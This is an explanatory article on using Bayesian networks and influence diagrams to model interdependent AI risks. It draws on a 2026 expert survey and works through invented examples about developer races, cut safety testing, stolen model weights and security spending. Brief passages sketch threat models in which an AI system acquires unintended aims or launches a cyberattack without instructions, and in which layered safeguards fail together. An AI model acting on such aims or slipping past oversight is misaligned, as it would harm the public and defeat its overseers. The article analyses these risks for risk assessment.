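# Bayesian networks and influence diagrams for modelling interdependent AI risks

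## Why are separate probabilities for each AI risk not enough?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to discuss them one at a time: cyberattacks, engineered diseases, mass unemployment, loss of control over AI systems. But these risks affect one another, which a plain list doesn't show. Bayesian networks and influence diagrams are two related methods for calculating with uncertain events that affect one another. A large recent list appears in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks.

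The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave a catastrophic outcome an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed cost-effective countermeasures, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and did not fall below 5% for any.

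These numbers are open to doubt because the panellists are specialists in AI risk without a forecasting record, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. But even if every figure were exactly right, a reader could not work out from them how likely AI is to cause at least one catastrophe by 2030.

### What has to happen, and by when

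A probability applies to an event, which either happens or does not within a stated period and is defined precisely enough that people can judge it afterwards. "AI causes a catastrophe" does not yet meet this definition, partly because it gives no period. A harm with a steady 2% chance each year has about a 10% chance of happening within five years and about a 64% chance within fifty, so two people who quote 10% and 64% may agree completely.

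It also lacks a threshold. The survey's catastrophic level meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives "the collapse of democratic norms or privacy" as an example of such intangible harm. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would come to $100 billion, and the panel would have to call it catastrophic even in a future that goes well overall. The same panellist asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. Neither level covered it, because "severe" stopped at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion.

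Thresholds are easily lost when estimates are retold. Axios, in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, opened its report of the survey with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but the 21% also covers financial losses with no deaths. The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that gave AI catastrophe a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030. One of those tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths. Some of the gap must come from the definition and some from the different respondents, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

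### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

This example uses two events, both with a deadline of September 2030, and its numbers are invented. In the first, a leading AI company releases a model without finishing its own safety tests. In the second, an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $100 billion in losses.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed release | 6% | 14% | 20% |
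| No rushed release | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The 10% at the bottom of the first column is the marginal probability of an attack, which is its probability whether or not there is a rushed release. The four inner cells are the joint distribution, which gives a probability for each combination of the two events. These add up to 100%. A conditional probability is the chance of one event once we know whether another has happened. The chance of an attack is 30% (6 out of 20) given a rushed release and 5% (4 out of 80) without one. Conversely, anyone who learns of an attack should raise their probability that there was a rushed release from 20% to 60%.

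Two events are independent if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives the probability that both happen only if they are independent. Here, multiplying would give 20% × 10% = 2%, a third of the true 6%.

The survey supplies marginal probabilities and nothing else. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that 18 events have exactly 10% each. If they always coincide, so that either all of them happen or none does, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, which is 15%, and the chance of at least one is 85%. If they exclude one another as far as possible, the chance is 100%. (They cannot all exclude one another, since ten such events would already use up every possible future. Eighteen can be arranged so that every future contains one or two of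 them.)

| How the 18 events relate | At least one | Two or more | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| They are independent | 85% | 55% | practically 0% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The same list of probabilities is compatible with both the first and third rows, and the expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in every row. But a government preparing for the first row would plan for a small chance of everything going wrong at once, while one preparing for the third would plan for separate disasters happening almost constantly.

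Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. In a press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), the researchers advised against combining the figures into a single number, partly because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so one disaster could be counted twice. One panellist thought that a lack of transparency in AI systems did no great harm to society by itself, because other entries on the list already captured its consequences. If this is right, some of the 18 events are not separate.

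### How AI risks depend on one another

Double counting would disappear with better definitions. Real dependence would not, and it comes in at least three forms.

One event can cause another. A panellist who gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm called it "a direct cause of other harms", naming racing between developers and unsafe deployment. Anyone who accepts this and then becomes more pessimistic about governance has to raise their probabilities for racing and unsafe deployment too, but they can forget to do so when each probability is listed separately.

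Two events can also share a cause, and then they tend to occur together even if neither affects the other. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single AI model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development, so one badly protected model makes all three more likely. Another panellist placed competition between developers "upstream" of many of the risks on the list. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an all-out race between developers, and each of the 18 events has a 40% chance of happening if the race occurs and a 2.5% chance if it does not. Each event still has a marginal probability of 10%, but the chance of at least one is 49%, instead of the 85% it would be if the events were independent. It is lower because the catastrophes cluster in futures with a race, which have about seven on average, while futures without a race most often have none. Shared causes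 also change the policy conclusions, because reducing competition or protecting the model makes both cyberattacks and disinformation less likely, while stopping a disinformation campaign does nothing about cyberattacks.

In the last form, two events may do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, even if they are statistically independent. One panellist described the three largest AI companies accumulating a critical mass of personal data and selling it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance. The combination is a different kind of harm from any of its parts. In an example with numbers (again invented), an AI-assisted epidemic and an AI-enabled attack that shuts down hospitals each have a 10% chance of happening. Each alone would kill 1 million people, but together they would kill 20 million. Listing the two risks separately and adding their expected deaths gives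 200,000. The correct figure is 380,000 if the events are independent, and 1.1 million if a shared cause raises the chance of both happening from 1% to 5%. Of that 1.1 million, 1 million comes from the two events happening together, which the list leaves out.

### Chains, lists and fault trees

Arguments about AI catastrophe often take one of two forms. A conjunctive argument, or AND chain, describes a series of steps that must all happen: developers build a highly capable system, it acquires aims they did not intend, their safeguards fail, and nobody can correct the failure in time. A disjunctive argument, or OR list, describes several routes to disaster, any one of which is enough. Ten independent steps with a probability of 80% each have only an 11% chance of all happening, while ten independent routes with a probability of 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one leads to disaster.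 A sceptic can therefore lower the estimated risk by splitting the story into more steps, and a worried writer can raise it by thinking of more routes, without either of them learning anything about AI.

The probability that every step in a chain occurs is a product of conditional probabilities: the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. This rule is correct however the steps depend on one another. The mistake people make in practice is to estimate each step by itself and multiply those figures, which assumes that the steps are independent.

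Layered protection, which engineers call defence in depth, illustrates the problem. Suppose a dangerous flaw does harm only if the developer's tests, the regulator and the customer's monitoring all miss it, and each layer fails 20% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.8% chance that all three fail, but this is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that the layers share a cause of failure: there is a 25% chance of an intense race, in which each layer fails half the time because everyone is in a hurry, and otherwise each fails 10% of the time. Each layer still fails 20% of the time overall. But all three fail together in 12.5% of the futures with a race and 0.1% of those without, which averages out at 3.2%, four times the first answer. The first layer fails with probability 20%, the second with 35% once the first has failed, and the third with 46% once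 both have, because each failure makes it more likely that there is a race.

This worry extends beyond invented numbers. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to press for weaker regulation. On their account, the two groups the panel held most responsible for safety could both weaken at once, instead of making up for each other.

A similar problem affects formulas that multiply quantities instead of steps. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists uses a standard national-security formula in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. It notes that AI may affect all three at once, because attackers can do more, opaque systems have more weak points, and defenders have less time to respond. Suppose AI is equally likely to double all three factors or change none of them. Each factor then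 increases to 1.5 times its current value on average, and multiplying these averages gives a risk 3.4 times today's. The true average is 4.5 times today's risk, because the factors double together, so risk is equally likely to rise eightfold or stay the same.

Dependence can also make a chain of failures less likely. If an early failure frightens a government into enforcing its rules, later safeguards become stronger when they are needed, and multiplying the separate probabilities gives too high an answer. When shared causes push every step the same way, wrongly assuming independence underestimates the probability that all the steps happen (an AND chain) and overestimates the probability that at least one happens (an OR list), as with the estimate that fell from 85% to 49%.

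Most realistic stories mix the two shapes, and engineers have long drawn such mixtures as fault trees. A fault tree starts with a failure at the top and breaks it down into the combinations of events that would produce it. The event above an AND gate requires every event below it, while the event above an OR gate requires only one. For the $100 billion cyberattack, an OR gate might join two ways for an attack to begin: people launch it with the help of AI (10%), or an AI system launches it without instructions (5%). An AND gate then joins this to the defenders' failure to contain the attack (20%). Assuming independence, the chance that an attack begins is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%, and multiplying by 20% gives 2.9% for the top event.

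The drawing is useful even without numbers, because whoever makes it has to specify which failures are sufficient and which are merely necessary. But the 2.9% is only as reliable as the assumption that the failures are independent. Engineers can add a shared cause as a separate box that feeds several branches, which works well for a power cut that disables every pump in a plant. It works less well for a race between AI developers, because the race makes each safeguard more likely to fail without guaranteeing that any particular one will, and a plain AND or OR gate can't represent that increase in likelihood.

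In principle, writing down the whole joint distribution would solve this problem, as in the four-cell table above. But for 18 events the table would have 262,144 cells, and the survey gives only 18 numbers. No panel of experts could fill in the rest. Forecasters developed cross-impact analysis to address the same problem by asking how each development changes the likelihood of the others. A Bayesian network represents the dependence by recording, for each event, only the other events that directly affect it.

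## How does a Bayesian network represent linked events?

In a Bayesian network, each event is a node, usually drawn as a circle, with a small table of probabilities. Arrows join some of the nodes. Together the tables determine the joint distribution, so its full table of 262,144 cells doesn't have to be filled in by hand.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl was using the name "Bayesian network" by 1986, and his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Pearl, 1988) gave the standard account of the method. *Bayesian Networks without Tears* (Charniak, 1991) called that book the best summary of the method but described the ideas as "a product of many hands". *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) traced such diagrams back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. Early users built Bayesian networks to diagnose diseases and faulty machines, and their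 use for AI risk is recent. Two reasons for this use, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), are that the arrows record which steps of, say, a cyberattack depend on earlier steps, and that analysts can update the results when a new test or incident comes in.

### Four events and nine numbers

The following example uses invented numbers and has four events that may happen by a shared deadline: the leading AI developers race one another (R), at least one of them cuts its safety testing short (S), someone steals the weights of a leading model (T), and there is a catastrophic incident (H). The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

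An arrow from one event to another makes the first a parent of the second. Here the race is a parent of both cut testing and theft, because a developer in a hurry neglects its tests and its security. Cut testing and theft are both parents of the incident. Each event has a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of its parents' states.

| Event | Parents | Probability of the event |
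|---|---|---|
| R: developers race | none | 30% |
| S: safety testing cut short | R | 80% with a race, 10% without |
| T: model weights stolen | R | 50% with a race, 5% without |
| H: catastrophic incident | S and T | 20% given both, 4% given exactly one, 0.2% given neither |

The arrows must not form a loop: nobody who follows them should ever arrive back at the starting point. This rule guarantees that the events can stand in a list with every parent ahead of its children, and the calculations depend on such a list. Without the rule, the tables could contradict one another. If A happened exactly when B did, and B happened exactly when A did not, no joint distribution would fit. (Real feedback, such as an incident that calms the race down, needs a network that repeats over time steps.)

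The network needs nine numbers: one for the race, two each for cut testing and theft, and four for the incident, since "exactly one" covers two rows of its table. The probability that an event does not happen needs no separate entry because it is 100% minus the probability that it does. The full joint distribution of the four events has 16 cells, which add up to 100%, so it needs 15 numbers. The network saves only six numbers here, but if each of the survey's 18 events had at most three parents, 144 numbers would be enough to replace the 262,143 that the full table needs.

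### Where the saving comes from

The rule for chains of events, which multiplies each step's probability given all the earlier steps, works for any four events whatever:

P(R, S, T, H) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(T | R, S) × P(H | R, S, T)

The upright bar means "given". This formula saves nothing, because its four factors need 1, 2, 4 and 8 numbers, which makes 15 again. The saving comes from two arrows that the drawing leaves out. There is no arrow between cut testing and theft, so S drops out of the third factor. There is no arrow from the race straight to the incident, so R drops out of the fourth. What remains is the factorisation, in which each event appears once, given its parents:

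P(R, S, T, H) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(T | R) × P(H | S, T)

Each missing arrow is therefore an assumption. Leaving out the arrow between testing and theft assumes that, once we know whether there is a race, learning about testing doesn't change the probability of theft. Leaving out the arrow from the race to the incident assumes that a race leads to an incident only through cut testing or theft. A modeller might well reject the second assumption, for instance because racing companies also rush their products into hospitals and power grids. Adding that arrow would require four more numbers. If a modeller draws every arrow that the ban on loops allows, the network makes no independence assumptions, but it needs as many numbers as a full table of joint probabilities.

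*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) gives a general formal definition, in which a set of variables is a Bayesian network with respect to a drawing if each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. A variable's descendants are the variables we can reach from it by following arrows. The paper notes that this condition is equivalent to the factorisation.

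Another advantage is that the tables cannot contradict one another. Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, pointed out that people who specify how three events relate, pair by pair, will normally produce inconsistent numbers. Suppose A, B and C each have a 50% chance. If A always coincides with B, and B always coincides with C, then A must also coincide with C, so a separate estimate of 25% for "A and C" would be inconsistent. In a network, each of the nine numbers can take any value from 0% to 100%, whatever the others are, and the result is always a valid joint distribution, though it may still be wrong.

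Pearl also argued that people judge whether one thing depends on another more easily than they judge how much, and that a sound graph is still useful when its probabilities are imprecise. This is plausible for a doctor who has seen thousands of patients, but less reassuring for catastrophic AI risk, because Jackson and colleagues observe that experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers.

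### From the tables to the probability of an incident

The probability that testing is cut is a weighted average over futures with and without a race: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%. The same calculation for theft gives 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%.

To find the probability that cut testing and theft both occur, we have to multiply before averaging. The probability of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% in a race and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% without one. Weighting these by the probabilities of a race and no race gives 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 12.35%. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities would give 0.31 × 0.185 = 5.7%, less than half the correct figure.

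The probability of an incident then follows from the eight possible combinations of the first three events.

| Race | Testing cut | Theft | Probability | Chance of incident | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 12% | 20% | 2.40% |
| yes | yes | no | 12% | 4% | 0.48% |
| yes | no | yes | 3% | 4% | 0.12% |
| yes | no | no | 3% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.35% | 20% | 0.07% |
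| no | yes | no | 6.65% | 4% | 0.27% |
| no | no | yes | 3.15% | 4% | 0.13% |
| no | no | no | 59.85% | 0.2% | 0.12% |

The contributions add up to 3.59%, or 3.60% using the rounded figures in the table. The first row accounts for 12% of all futures but two-thirds of the incidents.

If cut testing and theft kept their marginal probabilities but were independent, the answer would be 2.78% rather than 3.59%. For this one figure, the difference may not be worth the trouble of modelling the dependence. If the 20% in the incident's table should be 10%, the answer falls from 3.59% to 2.35%, which is a bigger change than ignoring the dependence, and nobody could claim to know that number to within a factor of two. The network is more useful for questions that begin "what if we learn that…", where ignoring the dependence causes larger errors.

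### Updating on evidence

Suppose we learn that someone has stolen a leading model's weights, but not how. This rules out futures without a theft, leaving the 18.5% that contain one. Futures with a race account for 15 of those 18.5 percentage points (0.3 × 50%), so the probability of a race rises from 30% to 15 ÷ 18.5 = 81%. Testing is cut in 12.35 of the 18.5 points, so the probability of cut testing rises from 31% to 67%. The probability of an incident rises to 0.67 × 20% + 0.33 × 4% = 14.7%, about four times what it was before the news.

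No arrow runs from theft to cut testing, but arrows run from the race to both. Learning of a theft changes the probability of a race, against the direction of the first arrow, and this changes the probability of cut testing, along the second. An analyst working from a list of separate probabilities could easily have raised the estimate for an incident and left the one for cut testing at 31%.

We can also use the same tables to reason backwards from an incident. If we know only that an incident occurred, the probability that testing was cut short is 90%, the probability of a race is 84% and the probability of a theft is 76%. An investigator could start by checking whether testing was cut short, though all three probabilities are well above their starting values.

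### Which evidence matters

Learning about one event changes the probability of another only if the information can pass between them along the arrows, in either direction. Whether it can pass depends on which of three arrangements the arrows form.

The race is a common cause of cut testing and theft. News of a theft raises the probability of cut testing only because it makes a race more likely. If we already know there is a race, the probability of cut testing is 80% and stays at 80% when the theft comes to light, because knowing the common cause blocks the path between cut testing and theft.

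Something similar happens in a chain, where one event leads to a second and the second to a third. Knowing the second event blocks the chain, so learning about the first no longer changes the probability of the third. After the theft, the probability of an incident is 14.7%. If we learn that there is a race, it rises to 16.8%, because a race makes cut testing more likely. But if we already know that testing was cut short, the probability is 20%, and learning of the race doesn't change it.

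A common effect works the other way round, because observing it can make independent causes dependent. As a separate example, suppose a large company's computers go down whenever there is an AI-enabled attack or a botched software update, and never otherwise. The two causes are independent and each has a 10% chance. If we don't know whether the computers went down, news of a botched update tells us nothing about an attack. The chance of an outage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, so if we learn that one happened, the probability of each cause rises to 10 ÷ 19, or about 53%. If engineers then confirm a botched update, that fully accounts for the outage, and the probability of an attack falls back to 10%. If they rule the update out, it rises to 100%. Pearl called this pattern "explaining away" in his 1988 book.

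Indirect evidence of the common effect is enough to make its causes dependent on each other. Suppose a newspaper reports an outage 90% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. Given the report alone, the probability of an attack is 43%, and it still falls back to 10% once a botched update is confirmed.

This can mislead anyone who learns about risks by collecting accidents. In a dataset of outages only, an attack occurred in 10% of those with a botched update and 100% of those without, so the two causes seem negatively correlated even though they are independent overall.

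Explaining away can also be weak. In the four-event network, if we know that a race and an incident both occurred, the probability that testing was cut short is 95.8%. If we then learn of a theft, it falls only to 95.2%, because cut testing and theft are far more dangerous together than apart, so theft alone is a poor explanation for the incident. If we instead learn that there was no theft, it rises to 98.8%.

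Pearl combined the three arrangements into a test called d-separation. Two events are independent given what we know if every path between them is blocked. A chain or a common cause blocks a path if we know its middle event. A common effect blocks a path if we know neither the effect nor any of its descendants.

Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, give two theorems that justify the test. Every independence it finds holds whatever numbers the tables contain, and it finds every independence that can be detected without the numbers. Particular numbers can create extra independences. For example, if theft were just as likely with a race as without, the two would be independent despite the arrow between them. The paper also gives a method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows.

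Geiger and colleagues use the test to find which tables a given question needs, which can spare experts work on the rest. An analyst who wants only the marginal probability of theft needs the tables for the race and for theft, which hold three of the nine numbers. To work out how likely an incident is after a theft, the analyst needs all four tables but only seven of the nine numbers, because the two rows of the incident table that assume no theft don't affect the answer.

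### Seeing and doing

The 14.7% applies to a theft that we hear about. Suppose instead that a foreign intelligence service placed an agent inside the company years ago, and that he would have copied the weights whether or not the developers were racing. This theft is just as useful to the thief, but it gives us no evidence about whether they were racing.

In a Bayesian network this is an intervention. To represent it, the modeller sets theft to "yes" and deletes the arrow from the race to theft, since the race no longer has any say in the matter. In the factorisation, this removes the factor for theft and leaves the others alone:

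P(R, S, H | do(T)) = P(R) × P(S | R) × P(H | S, T)

Pearl's "do" marks an event that somebody has brought about. The probability of a race stays at 30% and the probability of cut testing stays at 31%, so the probability of an incident is 0.31 × 20% + 0.69 × 4% = 9.0%.

The two answers differ because they use different probabilities of a race. If there is a theft, the chance of an incident is 16.8% in a race and 5.6% without one, however the theft came about. We weight these figures by the original chances of a race and no race, 30% and 70%, if we intervene to cause the theft, and by the updated chances, 81% and 19%, if we only learn that it happened. The first calculation uses what Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, calls the adjustment formula, which conditions on the parents of the event we intervene on and then averages over them using their prior probabilities.

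The difference matters most when someone wants to know how much good it would do to prevent the theft.

| Probability of an incident | With theft | Without theft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| We observe whether there is a theft | 14.7% | 1.1% | 13.6 points |
| Someone causes or prevents the theft | 9.0% | 1.4% | 7.6 points |

Incident probability is 13.6 points higher in futures with thefts than in those without, but 6 of those points arise because thefts are more common in races, which also lead developers to cut testing. A researcher who only compared the two groups might attribute the whole gap to theft. Perfect security would reduce the overall probability of an incident from 3.6% to 1.4%, but not to 1.1%, because the race would continue and developers would still cut testing.

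If nobody can tell whether there is a race, another event can sometimes stand in for the missing parent. The misleading part of the association between theft and the incident runs from theft back to the race, then forward through cut testing to the incident. An analyst who knows whether testing was cut can block this path by averaging over cut testing at its original probability of 31%, which again gives 9.0%. Pearl calls the general rule the back-door criterion because the paths it blocks begin with an arrow pointing into the manipulated event.

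### When may an arrow be read as a cause?

The last few paragraphs relied on the arrows pointing from causes to effects, but the earlier calculations did not. Pearl's simplest example is an arrow from fire to smoke. With the right tables, an arrow from smoke to fire gives the same joint distribution and can be used to answer every question about evidence equally well. But the joint distribution does not show that putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke does nothing to the fire. Charniak adopted the name "Bayesian network" partly because it is neutral about whether the arrows represent causes.

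In the four-event network, two of the arrows are reversible in this way. If theft instead causes the race, because a rival obtains the weights and catches up quickly and everyone starts to hurry, the arrows run from theft to the race and from the race to cut testing. Theft keeps its marginal probability of 18.5%, and the race has a probability of 81% after a theft and 18% otherwise. All 16 cells of the joint distribution stay the same (apart from rounding), and so does every result about evidence. But theft now has no parents, so bringing it about from outside removes no arrows. The theft makes a race more likely, which makes cut testing more likely, and the probability of an incident is 14.7% instead of 9.0%.

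Observation alone cannot show which of these two networks is right, even with perfect records of thousands of similar worlds. Pearl's 2014 survey gives a result he and Thomas Verma proved in 1990, that two networks can represent the same joint distributions exactly when they join the same pairs of events and have the same common effects of causes with no arrow between them. The two networks here meet this condition because they join the same pairs and the incident is the only such common effect in each. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) concludes that programs which learn networks from observational data cannot choose between such networks by their independences.

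So the direction has to come from somewhere else, such as an experiment, the order of events in time, or knowledge of how things work. Pearl suggests asking which event responds to the other. For theft and racing, both answers are believable, and each may influence the other.

Besides arrows that point the right way, Pearl requires each table to describe a stable mechanism, one that stays the same when somebody interferes elsewhere. If news of the spy frightened companies into restoring their tests, the table for cut testing would no longer hold and 9.0% would be too high. The influences that the drawing leaves out must also be independent of one another. Suppose a hostile government both steals weights and mounts attacks that need no stolen weights. If the drawing has no node for that government, thefts will seem to cause incidents that the government would have caused anyway. Adding the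 node solves the problem, but modellers can only do this if they have thought of that influence.

Reading the arrows as causes requires the network to include every important shared cause of the events it models. This is hard for AI risk because nobody has yet seen those events. A cautious modeller can still use the network to update on evidence, which only requires the arrows to represent the dependences correctly. Estimates of a policy's effect require the causal reading, so they deserve more doubt.

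### How software finds the answers

Four events are manageable with pencil and paper. For larger networks, software uses the factorisation to avoid ever writing out the full joint distribution.

Variable elimination removes events from the calculation one at a time. To find the probability of an incident, a program can begin by removing the race. Three tables mention the race, so the program multiplies them and adds the results for "race" and "no race". This leaves a table with four entries: 12.35% for both cut testing and theft, 18.65% for cut testing only, 6.15% for theft only and 62.85% for neither. The program multiplies this table by the incident's table, adds up over testing and theft in the same way, and gets 3.59% for the incident. If there is evidence, the program first sets the known events to their values, and at the end it rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

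Here the largest table in the calculation has eight entries instead of 16. For a chain of 30 events, the joint distribution has more than a billion entries, but a program that works along the chain from one end never needs a table with more than four.

Variable elimination answers one question at a time. Junction trees, also called clique trees, suit a user who wants the updated probability of every event. The program groups the events into overlapping clusters, here one with race, testing and theft and another with testing, theft and incident. It then passes information between the clusters until they give the same probabilities for the events they share. Zhang and Poole, in *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*, note that this gives the probabilities of all the single events, for a fixed set of evidence, in about twice the time needed for one. Variable elimination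 has the advantage that it can ignore parts of the network that don't affect the answer.

The remaining approach is sampling, which gives approximate answers. The program follows the arrows to draw a random future, starting with whether there is a race, then testing and theft, then the incident. Out of 10,000 such futures, about 359 should contain an incident, give or take 20 or so. To estimate a probability given that a theft has happened, the simplest version discards every future without a theft, or about 8,150 of the 10,000. This method handles rare events poorly, and those matter most in this field. If a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100,000, then 10,000 random futures will most likely contain none. Better sampling methods concentrate on the futures relevant to the question, but they need more care.

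Exact calculation is hard in general because removing an event can link many others together. In Pearl's account, the computation needed by the main exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster of events that the program must handle at once. A cluster of 40 yes-or-no events already needs a table with about a trillion entries. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the best order for eliminating events is also hard, so programs rely on rules of thumb. *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, a page from CNRS, the French national research centre, lists approximate inference among the problems that researchers have proved NP-hard.

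The difficulty of computing an answer depends on both the number of events and how densely the arrows connect them. Zhang and Poole tested their methods on two medical networks with 364 and 421 nodes. Their 1990s computer ran out of memory while building the junction trees, even after they had simplified the networks with the best techniques then available. On the same hardware, a version of variable elimination that also exploited the structure inside the tables answered almost all of their randomly generated questions with up to 20 observations. For 18 yes-or-no AI risks, an ordinary laptop could store the full table of 262,144 probabilities and answer any question by brute force, if someone could supply those probabilities.

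## What does an influence diagram add?

The four-event network gives a catastrophic incident a probability of 3.59%, but a government can't use the network alone to decide whether to pay for better security. The decision also depends on what the security costs, how much it reduces the risk and how bad an incident would be. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decision nodes and value nodes added to represent this information.

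According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. The usual tool at the time was the decision tree, which draws a separate branch for every possible sequence of choices and events, and the region had too many scenarios for that. The founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* by Ronald Howard and James Matheson, dates from 1981 (some references say 1980 or 1984) and was reprinted in *Decision Analysis* in 2005. Howard and Matheson wanted a description of a problem that a computer could process and that people without technical training could understand.

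### Decisions, values and what the decider knows

Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, sets out the usual conventions. Circles represent uncertain events, with the same probability tables as before. Rectangles represent decisions, which have a list of options and no probabilities. Diamonds represent value nodes, which give a number for how good or bad each outcome is.

An arrow's meaning depends on where it points. An arrow into an event shows that the event's probabilities depend on the node the arrow comes from, and an arrow into a value node shows that the value depends on that node. An arrow into a decision shows what the decider knows when choosing. So an arrow from the race to the security decision would mean that the government finds out whether there is a race before it chooses. It would not mean that a race pressures the government to act, though it's easy to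 misread it that way.

A textbook appendix also called *Influence Diagrams* gives three rules for drawing one. The diagram must have no loops and a single measure of value, and anything known at one decision must still be known at the next.

In the running example, the government can leave security as it is or pay 10 units of money to improve it. An incident costs 1,000 units. (A unit could be a million dollars or a billion, as long as both costs use the same one.)

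| | Theft in a race | Theft without a race | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security as it is | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| Better security | 20% | 2% | 10 |

The diagram therefore needs new arrows from the decision to theft, and from both the decision and the incident to the value node. The other tables stay the same. For now no arrow points into the decision, because the government has to choose without knowing whether there is a race.

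Some people draw influence diagrams without numbers. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used decision nodes to mark where interventions could help, but they would have needed numbers to choose between the interventions.

### Is the security worth its price?

The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is the number in the value node, and expected utility is its average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities under that option:

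EU(d) = Σ P(r, s, t, h | d) × U(d, h)

Here d is the option, r, s, t and h stand for whether each of the four events happens, and Σ means summing over all 16 combinations. Everything in this example is a cost, so we can drop the minus signs and look for the lowest expected loss, which is the price of the security plus 1,000 times the probability of an incident.

Better security lowers the probability of a theft from 18.5% to 7.4%, and the probability of an incident from 3.59% to 2.26%. The expected loss is 35.9 units without it and 32.6 with it (22.6 from incidents plus 10 for the security). The government should buy the better security, though it gains only 3.3 units on average.

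The loss of 1,000 units from an incident is uncertain, but the decision doesn't require an exact figure. Security lowers the probability of an incident by 1.33 percentage points, so it is worth 10 units whenever the loss from an incident exceeds about 754 units, the break-even loss (10 divided by the reduction in probability). A minister who puts the loss at 1,000 units and a campaigner who puts it at 50,000 can agree to buy the security without settling their disagreement, because both estimates are above the break-even loss.

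They do have to agree on the probabilities. If cut testing and theft together give a 10% chance of an incident instead of 20%, the break-even loss rises to about 1,710 and the minister should change her mind. The direction of the arrows matters too, because a decision is an intervention. If theft causes the race, as in the alternative network that fitted the same observations, preventing thefts also prevents some races. The same reduction in thefts then lowers the probability of an incident to 2.08%, and the break-even loss falls to about 662.

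### Solving a diagram by removing nodes

With two options and four events, we can work out the probability of an incident once for each option. Larger diagrams need a more systematic method. Shenoy credits the basic idea to a 1983 dissertation by Scott Olmsted. Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) then gave an algorithm that finds the best choices in any well-formed diagram without first turning it into a decision tree.

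The program removes one node at a time, as in variable elimination, but it also updates the value node as it goes. It removes an event by averaging over whether the event happens, and a decision by keeping the best option.

In the example, the program removes the incident node first. An incident counts as a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 200 if testing is cut and theft occurs, 40 if only one of these happens, and 2 if neither does. The value node now depends directly on testing and theft. Next, the program removes theft. If there is a race and testing is cut, for instance, the expected loss is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 40 = 120 with current security and 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 40 + 10 = 82 with better security. Removing testing in the same way leaves a small table of expected losses.

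| | Security as it is | Better security |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 100.2 | 69.5 |
| No race | 8.3 | 16.8 |
| Average, with a 30% chance of a race | 35.9 | 32.6 |

The program removes the two remaining nodes, the race and the decision, in an order that depends on what the government knows. If the government must choose without knowing about the race, the program averages over the race first and then picks the lower figure in the bottom row, 32.6. If the government will know, the program picks the lower figure in each of the first two rows, 69.5 and 8.3, and then averages those. In general, the program first removes the events the decider can't see, then the decision, then the events the decider can see.

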